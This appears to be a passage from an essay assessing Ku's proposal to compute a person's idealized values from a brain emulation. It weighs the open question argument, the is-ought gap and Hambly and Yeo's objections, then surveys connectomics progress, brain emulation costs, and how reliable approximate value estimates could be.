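The numbers record how strongly each person approves of an action. The function has no undefined steps, and a programmer who tested it only on Anna would get the expected answers with 100 percent test coverage. But it calculates what a person approves of, so it returns "True" for the slave trader. Only its name connects it to morality. If the programmer renamed it `approved_by`, it would do the same thing, and nobody would object to its answer about the trader.

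A programmer could add a test that requires "False" for the trader, and the function would fail it. But to write that test, the programmer must already believe that selling slaves is wrong. Ku's definition is far more sophisticated, but someone could test it in the same way, against moral judgments that nearly everyone shares. Those tests would be useful, but the evidence about morality would come from the judgments, and the code would only make it easier to compare them with the theory.

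### From the program's output to what Anna ought to do

Suppose someone ran Ku's program and found that Anna's rational utility function supports protecting cattle. By Moore's open question argument, Ku's definition fails if Anna can still sensibly ask, "I see that my idealized values support it, but is it right?"

Ku could reply, as Yudkowsky did, that the question seems open only because Anna can't see everything her concept contains. Nineteenth-century mathematicians could sensibly ask whether the modern definition of a continuous function captured what they had meant by "continuous", and it did. But this shows only that Ku's definition could be correct. A better test would be whether Anna still asked the question after studying every step that led to the result. If she did, and her doubts weren't due to confusion, that would be evidence against the definition.

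Hume's gap raises a related problem, which is easier to see if we write out the argument:

1. Anna ought to value whatever her rational utility function supports.
2. Her rational utility function supports protecting cattle.
3. So Anna ought to value protecting cattle.

The program establishes only the premise about Anna's utility function. Ku would say that premise 1 is true because of what "ought" means, just as the meaning of "bachelor" lets us infer "Tom is a bachelor" from "Tom is an unmarried man". If so, the step from "is" to "ought" is legitimate. But Anna still needs a reason to believe premise 1, which is a theory about what a moral word refers to.

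Hambly and Yeo argue that even if we had good reason to believe a theory of this kind, it couldn't give us new reasons to accept ethical conclusions. They mainly target Boyd's view that moral words refer to whatever regulates our use of them, but they extend the argument to several other theories.

They give three reasons for this. One is that people are unwilling to accept that a property makes an action right until they have checked whether it matters morally, for example by considering which actions are right and seeing whether those actions share it. A good theory of moral language has to respect this habit, but an argument that goes directly from a theory of reference to a moral conclusion leaves out the check. In a case that Hambly and Yeo take from the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, anti-egalitarian influences gradually reshape a society's moral views. A theory based only on how people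 use the word "right" might then imply that it refers to entrenching the advantages of the rich.

Another reason is circularity. Suppose visitors to a zoo see animals that look like zebras and conclude that they are zebras. It follows that the animals aren't mules painted with stripes. But the visitors can't use this reasoning to rule out painted mules, because the animals' appearance supports their conclusion only if they already have grounds for thinking that nobody has painted them. Similarly, philosophers defend theories of moral language partly by showing that the theories fit judgments we take to be true, such as that giving to charity is right. If they then use such a theory to conclude that giving to charity is right, they are concluding what they already assumed.

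Finally, Hambly and Yeo argue that the theory of reference is an unnecessary step. Someone kicking a ball between two white posts is evidence of a soccer game, whether or not the referee allows the goal. In the same way, our moral judgments support an ethical conclusion directly, and would support it just as well if the theory were false.

Ku has a fairly good answer to the complaint about checking. Hambly and Yeo concede that a version of moral functionalism based on *mature* folk morality may escape both this objection and the circularity objection, because people would reach mature folk morality by debating which actions really are right. Ku's program simulates similar reflection. In some of Anna's continuations, she considers whether the suffering of cattle matters, which is the kind of check Hambly and Yeo require. They also accept that Anna could rely on testimony, as long as somebody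 has done the checking. She could therefore treat the program's output as advice from someone very like herself who has thought about the question for longer.

Ku can also answer the charge of circularity by defending the theory of meaning with examples such as "soup" and "water", which require no moral assumptions. Hambly and Yeo themselves note that the charge applies only to theories that rely on their fit with moral judgments. But Ku then has to assume that "ought" works like "soup", which is doubtful because "ought" doesn't name the cause of any sensation.

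The complaint about the detour is the hardest to answer. Suppose the simulated Anna gives up beef because she learns that cattle suffer much as dogs do. The actual Anna could take this as a reason to give up beef even if Ku is wrong about what "ought" refers to, so the simulated Anna's reasons are more useful to her than the number in her utility function. A defender of Ku might say that our judgments about slavery don't directly settle whether to eat beef, but that a theory can extend clear judgments to unclear cases, as scientific theories do. Hambly and Yeo doubt that this helps as long as the theory's supporters merely assume the clear judgments. Their doubt is less convincing if we already have good reasons to think slavery wrong, since a theory that explains many well-supported judgments would seem to deserve some trust about others. Even so, the program would add to ordinary moral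 reasoning rather than replace it.

### How far away the data are

Ku thinks whole brain emulations would probably be an adequate input. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causes, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. A language model that had learned to imitate Anna's diary would be a simulation. If someone asked it about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably make one up. Ku needs an emulation because the program has to examine the causes of Anna's decisions.

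Neuroscientists have made the most progress with small animals. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (September 2026) announced a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 500,000 times as many. The table combines this result with the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

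| Animal | Wiring that researchers have mapped | Neurons they can record at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | Images of the whole brain; correction of the map continues | Neurons across about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | Complete, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | A cubic millimeter with about 120,000 neurons | About a million |
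| Human | About a cubic millimeter | Neurons in very small areas, in clinical settings |

The human sample is about 0.00007 percent of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Cost is another obstacle, since mapping a human brain would take $8.6 trillion at the roughly $100 per neuron that recent zebrafish projects spent. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion.

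Even a complete map would not be the causal model that Ku requires. Most connectomes contain little information about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and nobody can yet reliably infer what neurons do from their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passively recording a brain is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and observe the effects. Recordings last minutes or hours, but Ku's program has to predict how Anna's values would change over years. Current methods could also map Anna's brain in this detail only after her death, because they require cutting it into very thin slices.

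In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reported estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish were three to eight years away, and put a human emulation a few decades away. Even with enough computing power, scientists might have to infer what some of the neurons do. Ku's program also needs a causal model of the rest of the world, which a brain emulation doesn't provide.

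### Whether an approximation could be trusted

A practical version of the program would have to approximate both the brain and the search for its decision algorithm. Before relying on its results, we would want a guarantee that small approximation errors couldn't produce large errors in the values it attributes to Anna.

Estimates of Kolmogorov complexity can carry a limited guarantee. Vitányi describes work by Peter Bloem and colleagues, who showed that if the data come from a known class of processes, there is a computable estimate whose chance of being wrong by more than *k* bits falls exponentially as *k* grows. If the chance halved with each bit, an error of more than 20 bits would have a probability of about one in a million. But they didn't identify concrete classes for which the result could be used, and nobody knows which class would include human brains. Other methods quickly produce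 a list of programs certain to include one of almost minimal length, but they don't show which one it is.

Brain emulation doesn't have comparable guarantees. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. A model could also predict nearly all of Anna's neural activity and still be wrong about the few events that matter most to Ku, those in which Anna revises a basic value.

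Even very accurate estimates might not be enough, because Ku's program selects a single best decision algorithm. Suppose the algorithm in which Anna likes beef scores 0.901 and the one in which she eats it only out of habit scores 0.900. An error of 0.002 could change which algorithm is selected, and so what the AI serves her. The program could avoid these sudden changes by averaging over all the algorithms that score well, which would make its errors easier to limit. But it would have to give the reversed account of Anna very little weight. If the ordinary and reversed accounts had equal weight, their values would cancel out, and the AI would conclude that she didn't care what she ate.
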